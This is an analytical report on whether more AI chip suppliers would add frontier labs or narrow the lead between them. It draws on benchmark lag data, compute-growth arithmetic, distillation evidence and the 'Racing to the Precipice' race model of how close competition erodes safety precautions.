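Mistral, a French company, is not among the labs that came fairly near. Its Mistral Large 4 had 26 points at the start of November, according to Raschka, against 65 for the best model later that month. The index mostly tests English, which may understate a European model, but surely not by 39 points. American export controls do not stop Mistral from buying Nvidia's best chips, but they do restrict the Chinese labs that have outperformed it, so legal access to good chips cannot be the main difference between them. Mistral could have bought more chips if it had raised enough money, and how much investors will provide depends on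 how likely they think it is to catch up.

The Chinese labs seem to have had skilled staff and efficient methods. They could also copy published techniques or train on a stronger model's answers, both of which take far less compute than developing the original technique or model. Data is harder to assess because labs disclose little about it.

Leading labs may also benefit from their own unreleased models, which followers cannot rent. Globaia summarises a November assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR guesses that roughly 80% of the speed-up comes from AI helping the researchers, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and the 80% is a subjective judgement. But if AI help accounts for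 even half that share, a new lab with as many chips as Anthropic would still progress more slowly.

Compute does matter, since every lab in the five-point table except Moonshot is on Epoch's list of the five labs with the most compute. This suggests that a large fleet of chips makes a lab a contender, though a lab can sometimes become one without it. That is a much weaker claim than that a lack of compute keeps the other labs out.

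### Entry and exit in 2025 and 2026

Six labs had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index in mid-July 2026, compared with two in early June. Z AI, a Chinese developer, was the first of the four newcomers, and xAI, Meta and Moonshot followed within nine days of one another in July. A fixed threshold exaggerates entry, because models keep improving and the count would rise eventually even if nobody gained on the leader. In this case the followers did gain, as the leader's margin over the next model fell from four points to one.

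Artificial Analysis describes the surge in terms of launches, scores and prices, and does not mention chip supply. Four labs with very different access to chips arrived within about six weeks, which also counts against a hardware explanation. All four were established developers with improved models. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded in 2025 by former OpenAI staff, released a model in November that scored 20 points. The model was deliberately small, so its score is weak evidence of what the company could build, but the release does not count as an entry to the frontier.

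No major lab shut down, but several slipped back. Moonshot was three points behind in July and six to eleven behind in September with the same model, after the leaders released new ones and the tests changed. A lab that waits a few months before its next release will usually drop out of the frontier, even if it never decided to leave.

The main merger was SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026. When Elon Musk, who ran both companies, announced it, he argued that AI computing would eventually have to move into orbit because power on Earth would run short. A wider choice of chip designers would not have changed that argument. xAI's lease to Anthropic is the clearest case of chip access changing a lab's position, and it strengthened Anthropic, which was already a leader.

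### How cheaper chips can raise the price of entry

Cheaper chips help leaders too, and this can cancel the benefit to a newcomer completely. Suppose a lab needs some fraction *k* of the leader's compute to come within five points. The leader spends *B* dollars at a price of *p* per unit, so it has *B*/*p* units. A newcomer that pays a price of *q* has to spend

*k* × *B* × (*q*/*p*).

If a second source halves both prices, *q*/*p* does not change, and neither does the cost of entry. With *B* at $10 billion and *k* at 0.3, entry still costs $3 billion. If the leader responds to cheaper chips by spending $15 billion, the cost of entry rises to $4.5 billion. It falls only when the newcomer's price drops relative to the leader's. With *B* at $10 billion, a newcomer that paid 30% less than the leader would need $2.1 billion, but it seems unlikely to get better terms than the largest customers.

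Halving the price of chips would halve the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, but the frontier is not fixed. So cheaper chips can easily add labs above a fixed score of 50 without adding any within five points of the leader.

Leading labs' compute budgets have been growing much faster than chips have been getting cheaper. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. A follower that wanted to keep the same fraction of OpenAI's compute would have to triple its spending too, whichever company's chips it bought. Part of OpenAI's compute spending goes to serving customers, so its budget for developing models may have grown at a different rate.

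The weak point in this argument is *k*. Moonshot's result suggests that *k* can be small, at least for a lab with very good researchers that follows closely behind others. But if *k* is small, compute was not much of a barrier. Alternative supply would most easily add a lab where *k* is large enough for chips to matter and the lab has been paying more for them than the leaders or has been unable to buy them.

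The reward for coming close to the leaders is also shrinking. In July, Meta's 51-point model cost $0.26 per task on the Intelligence Index, and Anthropic's 60-point model cost $2.75. By November, OpenAI was selling a model that matched its September flagship at about 15% of the cost per task. A newcomer five points behind has to compete with the leaders' cheap models. It may still enter for other reasons, such as prestige, national policy or the hope of overtaking the leaders later.

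### The labs that alternative chips could add

Chinese labs are the best candidates to join the frontier if chips become easier to get. They have skilled staff, efficient methods and many users, but export controls keep them from buying all the chips they can afford. Their orders for Nvidia chips far exceed what they expect to receive, so a lack of compute is probably holding back at least some of them. American alternatives would not help much, because the controls also restrict AMD's and Google's advanced chips. Huawei's chips could help, but its share of world shipments is still very small. If its output grew several-fold, one or two of Moonshot, Z AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek might stay within five points of the leader for more than a couple of months.

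Chip designers could also become frontier labs themselves. Amazon and Microsoft both design accelerators and can afford to train large models, and neither would need to get capacity from a competitor. Epoch does not know how much compute their own frontier projects have. Google's example suggests that they could do well in the long run, but its position in July shows that owning the chips does not guarantee a leading model.

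More chip suppliers would mostly help Meta and xAI stay at the frontier, which they have already reached at times. That could still matter for safety. If Meta, xAI and Google all stayed within five points of the top lab, the leader would have four close rivals instead of two, even with no new companies.

A new start-up is the least likely addition to the frontier labs. It would need billions of dollars, researchers whom richer companies are also trying to hire, and chips, for which it would have to wait behind customers that have reserved capacity years ahead. A second chip supplier might sell to it sooner or on better terms, but the start-up would still need the money and the researchers.

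## How chip access affects the gap between leader and followers

Even if alternative chips add no lab to the frontier, they could bring the labs already near it closer together, which is a danger in the race models, or push them further apart. The outcome depends on whether the followers' compute grows faster than the leader's and on how much of the leader's advantage comes from compute.

### Three measures of the gap

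The gap between two labs can be measured as a difference in benchmark scores, a number of months or a ratio of compute. Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, is a convenient scale for scores. The best score on the index rose from 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) to about 161 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026), or roughly 16 points a year. At that pace, a four-point lead equals about three months.

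In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 distinguishes two meanings of a gap in months. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Published figures are usually backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap is a forecast.

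The three measures can give very different gaps. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and DeepSeek released V3.2 nearly five months later. Epoch AI estimates that the two models score 147.1 and 146.6, but that Grok 4 took about 120 times as much computation to train. Part of that difference is probably waste, since Epoch guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored three points more with less than a seventh of the computation. Epoch labels its compute figures for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. But even if the Grok 4 figure is ten times too high, DeepSeek got practically the same score with about a twelfth of the computation.

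### From compute to months

Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and a follower has a quarter as much. The follower has what the leader had when the leader's compute was a quarter of its present size, and at fivefold growth that was about ten months ago. More generally, let the leader's compute grow by a factor of *g* a year and let the follower have 1/*R* of it. The follower then has the compute that the leader had *L* years ago, where *g* to the power *L* equals *R*. Solving for *L* and converting to months gives

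lag in months = 12 × ln *R* / ln *g*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is simple arithmetic and not a published estimate of how far behind any lab is. The table uses fourfold and fivefold growth because Epoch AI puts the yearly growth of frontier training runs in that range.

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Lag at fourfold growth | Lag at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 6 months | 5 months |
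| One quarter | 12 months | 10 months |
| One tenth | 20 months | 17 months |

The formula makes several assumptions, none of which is quite true. It assumes that compute alone determines capability, which means treating the two labs' researchers, data and methods as equally good. It also assumes that both labs use the same share of their compute to develop models, that the leader's growth has been steady, and that the follower grows at the same rate.

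If compute grows fivefold a year, doubling the follower's compute without changing the leader's planned growth shortens the lag by about five months. The reduction is the same whether the follower goes from a tenth to a fifth of the leader's compute or from half to parity. Doubling both labs' compute leaves the ratio between them, *R*, unchanged, so the lag stays the same. New chips narrow the gap only if they increase the followers' compute by a larger proportion than the leader's.

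A sudden increase in everyone's chip supply can still make followers look like they are catching up. Suppose a leader has a million H100-equivalents, a follower has 250,000, and both totals double. The follower now has 500,000, which the leader had only five months ago, so the backward-looking gap has fallen from ten months to five. But the leader now has two million, and the follower still needs ten months to reach that number at fivefold annual growth. The backward-looking gap then gradually returns to ten months. Measuring it just after the surge would therefore give too optimistic a view of the followers.

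If the leader's compute quadruples every year and a follower's only triples, in line with recent growth in the world's stock of compute, the follower falls about two and a half months further behind each year. Alternative chips that go mainly to the leaders would widen the gap further.

How far a follower lags in time also depends on how fast compute grows. Epoch expects the leading labs' compute to grow more slowly once they have absorbed most of the chips that other users now hold. If growth fell to twofold a year, a lab with a quarter of the leader's compute would be two years behind instead of ten months. The gap in benchmark points could stay the same, because every lab would be progressing more slowly.

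The formula predicts xAI's lag well but not Anthropic's. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 35% to 40% of OpenAI's compute, which implies a lag of eight or nine months at fourfold annual growth. Its Grok 4.3, released as a beta in April 2026, scored 149, just under the level GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier. The close match may be luck, since the confidence interval on Grok's score runs from 146 to 155. Anthropic had roughly 60% to 75% of OpenAI's compute and should have been three to five months behind, but in June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 was level with OpenAI's best model.

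### What cheaper chips do to the gap

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why cheaper compute does not by itself let followers catch up. In the paper's model, hardware determines how much computation a given sum buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that computation produces. An improvement in either has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders also advance.

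They illustrate this with three developers: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can build a model with some capability X. As compute gets cheaper, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor and the company have both moved well past X.

A second source of chips that lowers prices for everyone can increase the number of labs with a given dangerous capability without making the race any closer. Suppose the capability takes $4 billion of compute at current prices, and a follower has $2.5 billion to spend against the leader's $10 billion. If prices halve, the follower can build it for $2 billion, but the leader can still buy four times as much compute.

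The example with three developers assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from better hardware, but Pilz and colleagues later relax both assumptions. AI investment actually rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the growth came from the largest investors, which widened the gap. Companies that design their own chips probably pay less for them than outside customers do, and their own teams get them earlier.

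That last point counts against the idea that more chip designers means closer competition, because Google both designs chips and runs a frontier lab. Its cost advantage is probably modest, though. A lab that pays 30% less than a rival with the same budget gets about 43% more compute, which by the formula is a lead of less than three months if compute grows fivefold a year. Google would gain more from early access than from lower costs if it kept its newest chips to itself for longer than that lead, but it has been selling TPUs to Anthropic in very large quantities.

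Followers catch up when extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling and give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. At that point, leaders gain almost nothing from more compute, while followers keep improving until they reach the same ceiling.

Language models may be reaching such ceilings on some everyday jobs. Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that Z AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. This matters a good deal for the leaders' profits but less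 for the safety argument, which concerns the most capable models, where nobody has found a ceiling yet.

### The gap as measured

The best data on followers covers developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese labs with far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight developers are a reasonable stand-in for trailing labs in general, but data on them is little help in estimating the gap between, for example, Anthropic and Google.

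Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch measured the lag from the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This rule favors the followers, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose from four months to six. The average difference in score was eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is also equivalent to six months at a rate of 16 points a year.

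More recent figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, had extrapolated the trend in open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on that date. He did not believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's estimate seems to justify his doubts.

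Raschka also put Ergo, a model from Amazon, 177 days behind, almost three months more than Moonshot. Amazon has easier access to chips, because it designs its own accelerators while export controls limit which chips Moonshot can buy. But Amazon may not have put much of its compute into Ergo.

The lag is longer on some skills than others. On tests of how well models find and exploit software weaknesses, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the earlier GLM-5.2 with closed models and found a lag of four to seven months, depending on the test. GLM-5.2 matched a February 2026 Claude model on short tasks but only a November 2025 one on longer exercises. The institute's earlier internal measurements showed a gap of six to ten months, so open models seem to be catching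 up in cyber.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far followers trail the leaders. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open-weight developers may tune their models more for the public tests. Private tests may overstate the gap, because outside companies often host the open models for the testers and may run them badly.

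How far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails the frontier depends on the test. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader on the Intelligence Index, which Axios took as evidence of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tests, so Amodei's estimate and the Intelligence Index result could both be right.

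Frequent changes in the top place are the usual evidence that the gap among the leaders is small. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026. Their median time in the top place was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 stayed there the longest, at 98 days.

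The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch counts models, not labs. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini. In 2025 o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led one after another, so OpenAI seems to have kept the lead for more than five months, from June until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. None of the three models led for more than 61 days.

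Some changes of lead are also too small to be meaningful. ProPakistani, a news site, reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. Epoch's later estimates put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front, 161.3 to 161.0. Even a real change of lead is weak evidence of how far apart the labs are. Two equally good labs that each release a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks apart, would trade the lead every seven weeks if each new model were slightly better than the one released before it.

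### Why followers are closer than their chips suggest

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z AI and MiniMax combined. If compute grows fivefold a year, having less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute should have put Z AI at least 17 months behind. But its GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 152.7 on Epoch's index, a level the frontier had passed seven months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro.

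Published methods can explain part of the difference. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to recognise images with a given accuracy halved every nine months, or about a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Suppose language models improve at a similar rate and every lab gets the improvements immediately. Then the leader's effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year (5 × 2.5). Setting *g* to 12.5 in the formula gives a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute a lag of 11 months instead of 17. The follower loses this benefit if the leader keeps its new methods secret.

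Leading labs now publish much less than they used to, and Pilz and colleagues think new methods spread mainly when employees change companies. Followers can also work out a method from limited public information once they know it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less training compute.

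Epoch doubts that any of this closes a tenfold gap in compute. Staff and ideas move in both directions, and the leaders can also copy methods from open models. The leaders pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A follower that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own.

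Distillation, meaning here training a model on a stronger model's answers, probably helps followers more than leaders, because it mostly passes ability from stronger models to weaker ones. Epoch's evidence on how much it helps is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with about a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training process. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into other models took only about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of its output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs.

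Distillation has limits. When developers distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into a model with 32 billion, the score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 71.5% to 62.1%. With 7 billion parameters, it fell to 49.1%. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind but worse on other tasks. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold but not tenfold.

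This guess fits Z AI's results fairly well. At fivefold growth, the simple formula predicts a seven-month lag for a lab with about 40% of the leader's compute. Z AI had less than 10%, so if the formula is right about the remaining gap, the lab must have got at least four times as much out of each chip through distillation, copying and its own ideas combined. The comparison uses only one model on one index.

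If followers close so much of the gap by other means, extra chips would probably shorten their lag by less than the formula suggests. A lab that relies on a leader's outputs has to wait for the leader to release something, however many chips it has. More chips could shorten the training run that follows, and would also allow more experiments, which take up most of the compute that AI labs buy.

Those experiments matter most to a follower that wants to take the lead. A lab can get close to the frontier by copying and distillation, but to overtake the leaders it must find better methods faster than they do or match their compute. Alternative chip supply might therefore help a lab that is already close, such as Google, more than one that is seven months behind.

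### Models that leaders have not released

These measurements compare only models that outsiders can test. Leading labs sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which makes the true gap larger than the published one. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it and a follower releases its own immediately, a published gap of four months means a true gap of seven.

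Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners used the model before the public could. UK AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber skill it had seen. Epoch's general index has no score for Mythos Preview, so it showed OpenAI clearly in the lead that spring, when Anthropic may already have been level or ahead.

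Holding a model back also makes the gap harder to close. Followers cannot distil a model they cannot use, and in the meantime the leader can use it for its own research. Chinese labs probably lose the most, because they depend on distillation more than Google or Meta do.

Chip supply could affect how long leading labs wait to release their models. If a lab delays a release partly because it lacks the chips to serve millions of customers, extra supply would let it release sooner. The gap between released models would then widen for a while, even though the lab's internal capabilities had not changed, and followers would have a better model to learn from.

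## The basic race model: why a narrow gap means less safety

The leading labs are weeks or months apart, and the basic race model implies that this is dangerous. The model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016. The model includes a formula for how much safety a leader gives up as a rival gets closer.

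### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the race ends. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

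A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival wins safely. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to losing.

The model measures capability and safety on the same scale, and complete safety always reduces a team's capability by one point. If μ is 4, two random teams are more likely than not to be so far apart that the weaker one cannot catch up by cutting corners. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest possible team can beat any fully careful rival by skipping every precaution. Ability therefore matters more than risk-taking when μ is high.

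The scale can also be read as time. If complete safety would delay a lab by six months, a capability lead of 0.5 is a three-month lead.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Call the gap between the leader and the follower Δ (delta), and suppose the leader has chosen safety *s*. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap by cutting corners. If it does that, its AI works with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the follower gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

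*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*,

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can choose any safety level up to Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. Going higher would lose the race. Going lower would only make the leader's own AI more likely to fail. So the leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as *e*.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, generalise the model and show that the follower chooses 1 − *e* times the leader's safety, which makes their scores equal whenever the gap is smaller than *e*. The leader wins the tie, but would lose if it were even slightly more careful.

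Suppose teams A, B and C have capabilities of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0, and enmity is 0.5. A leads by 0.2, so its safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. B could win only with a safety level below 0.2, and losing is already worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to it, so it has no reason to cut safety that far. If A chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, B could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to B, compared with 0.3 for losing.

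| Change | A | B | C | Gap at the top | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B improves | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| C improves | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A improves | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| All improve | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B overtakes A | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |

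The table suggests that new chips make the race more dangerous if they help only the follower, safer if they help only the leader, and no more or less dangerous if they raise everyone's capability by the same amount. Most surprisingly, the danger stays the same when C gains far more than anyone else, because C would affect the race only by passing B.

With the November 2026 rankings, this would mean that extra chips for OpenAI would make Anthropic less careful immediately, whereas extra chips for Google, third on the Intelligence Index, would not do so until Google passed OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed for much of the alternative supply, so the effect of their deals depends on which gains more capability from its new chips and which is ahead at the time. They have traded places often enough that the same delivery could narrow the gap in one quarter and widen it in the next.

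The last row shows that a follower can also make the race safer by moving far enough ahead. The danger is greatest at an exact tie, when the winner takes no precautions. Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, explains this more generally by describing competitive pressure as the rate at which a lab's chance of winning rises with its investment in winning. There is no pressure when a lab is so far ahead or behind that extra investment makes no difference, but the pressure can become strong when rivals are level.

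In September, OpenAI's best model was two points ahead of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index, or about six weeks at the index's recent pace. If complete safety takes six months, a six-week lead is 0.25 on the race model's scale. The leader's safety would then be 0.25 with an enmity of 1 and 0.5 with an enmity of 0.5. Nobody knows how long complete safety would take, or whether it is possible at all, and the result is not a forecast of disaster. But if careful work takes months, a lead of a few weeks does not leave time for much of it.

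### What changes enmity

Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. In the formula, only the follower's enmity matters, because the follower decides whether to undercut.

The ownership ties between chip suppliers and labs could therefore have a small benefit. Because Google owns part of Anthropic, a win for Anthropic is also a partial win for Google. If Anthropic leads and Google is the closest follower, Google has less reason to cut corners than a rival with no stake would. Anthropic would not have the same incentive if Google led, since it does not own a large part of Google.

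Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise to the model: whoever wins gives part of its profits to good causes. All the teams value those causes to some extent, so the loser loses less. Suppose the winner of the three-team race pledges half its profits, and the teams regard a donation as 20% as bad as a disaster. The formula from Bova and colleagues multiplies enmity by

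(1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.56,

so enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and A's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. A also comes out ahead. It values the prize at only 0.9 after the donation, but it is much more likely to get it, and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65.

This result depends on every competitor joining and on the losers believing that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues point out that a company with enormous profits from AI might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

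### How the number of teams matters

More teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two. If the capabilities of *n* teams are random points on a line of length μ, they divide it into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length. The gap between the top two teams is one of those pieces, so its expected length is μ/(*n* + 1).

When μ is no larger than *e*, every possible gap is too small for complete safety. The average risk of disaster is then one minus the expected gap divided by enmity:

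risk = 1 − μ / (*e* × (*n* + 1)).

With μ and *e* both equal to 1, this is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When μ is larger than *e*, some leads are big enough for the leader to be completely safe. The formula then needs another term, because safety cannot go above 1:

risk = 1 − μ / (*e* × (*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e* × (*n* + 1) × μ^*n*).

If μ is 4 and *e* is 1, the risk for two teams is 1 − 4/3 + 27/48, or about 23%. For five teams it is 1 − 4/6 + 729/6144, or about 45%. A third team adds nine percentage points to the risk, and a tenth adds only three.

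These figures probably overstate the danger of a new lab, because the model gives a newcomer the same chance of being the best as anyone already in the race. When a race grows from four teams to five, the new team has a 40% chance of landing in the top two and otherwise changes nothing. A start-up with newly rented TPUs has a much smaller chance than that. If everyone knows that it is weak, it is in the position of team C. The formula fits better when a lab that has already been close to the top, such as Meta or xAI, gets enough chips to stay there.

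### What the teams know

So far, every team has known every capability. Armstrong and colleagues also work out two cases in which the teams know less.

In the no-information case, no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it ε × 1/*n*. The cost and the benefit balance when

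*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is larger.

In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. The same balancing gives

*s* = *x* / (*e* × (*n* − 1) + 1), again capped at 1.

Strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, while weak teams take more risks. The table gives the average risk of disaster in all three cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

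| Enmity | μ | Teams | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Ignorance is safest in every row because teams that know nothing cannot tell when gambling would help them most. With private information, a weak team knows that it is weak, but its gamble leads to a disaster only if it wins, which requires all its rivals to be weak too. The chance of that falls very quickly as μ rises. With public information, the danger comes from two strong teams that know they are close, and the chance of that falls much more slowly. Public information is still safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low, as seen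 in the rows with 0.5 and 1.

Adding teams never lowers the risk with no information or public information, but it sometimes does with private information. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak. But each team also becomes less careful as rivals are added, and with ten teams the risk is 34%.

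The finding that public information is riskier than private depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead use a probability of winning that depends on the difference in scores and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. With a score lead of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. When *m* is low, cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning, so both teams take more care, and the leader of a close race increases its care the most. In the case they plot, public information is safer than private when *m* is below about 6.

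Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with the early space race. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and put little priority on speed. When the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviets were ahead, the Americans hurried to catch up, launching their own satellite within four months. The example fits the model, but the researchers chose their cases to illustrate the theory, not to test it.

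Frontier labs are closer to the public case than to the other two. They can rent one another's released models, and outside testers publish scores within days, so their main secrets are their unreleased models. The top place on Epoch's index changes so often that a small lead today is a weak guide to who will be ahead in two years. Decisiveness may therefore be low, in which case public scores may do less harm than the original model suggests. Secrecy could also do harm that the model leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace.

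### Do the assumptions hold?

In the journal version of the paper, Armstrong and colleagues (2016) said its lessons depended on the results holding up in more realistic models. Researchers have since tested this with several models, whose results differ from the original's on some points that matter for chips.

In the original model, each team chooses its safety level once. A reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that a lab may change its precautions a great deal over time, especially if its leaders come to believe that their current work could be catastrophic. This is fair, but labs could also reduce their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues describe how each team trims its safety a little in response to the others until they all reach the equilibrium. Emery-Xu and colleagues read the history of the atomic bomb in a similar way. In 1939 and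 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing key results. As the uncertainty shrank and success looked close, the Americans put speed ahead of safety.

Developers can also have less reason to cut corners when they face the choice repeatedly. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds. Developers that ignore safety move faster and save money, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out all their gains. Only the careless developer bears this risk, so the model is a good description of a lab whose product fails badly in public but a poor one of a disaster that harms everybody.

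The assumption that safety only slows a lab down is partly true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But some work improves both safety and performance. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind gives the example of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their performance and makes their reasoning easier to check. In the same paper, Google DeepMind expects other safe designs to reduce performance, so the trade-off is weaker than *c* − *s* implies but does not disappear.

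Customers may also punish unsafe products. Anthropic has promoted the idea of a "race to the top", in which a lab that competes on safety forces the others to match it. The LessWrong post *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that companies rush to fix unreliable or untrustworthy models when customers complain, but it warns against relying on such a race.

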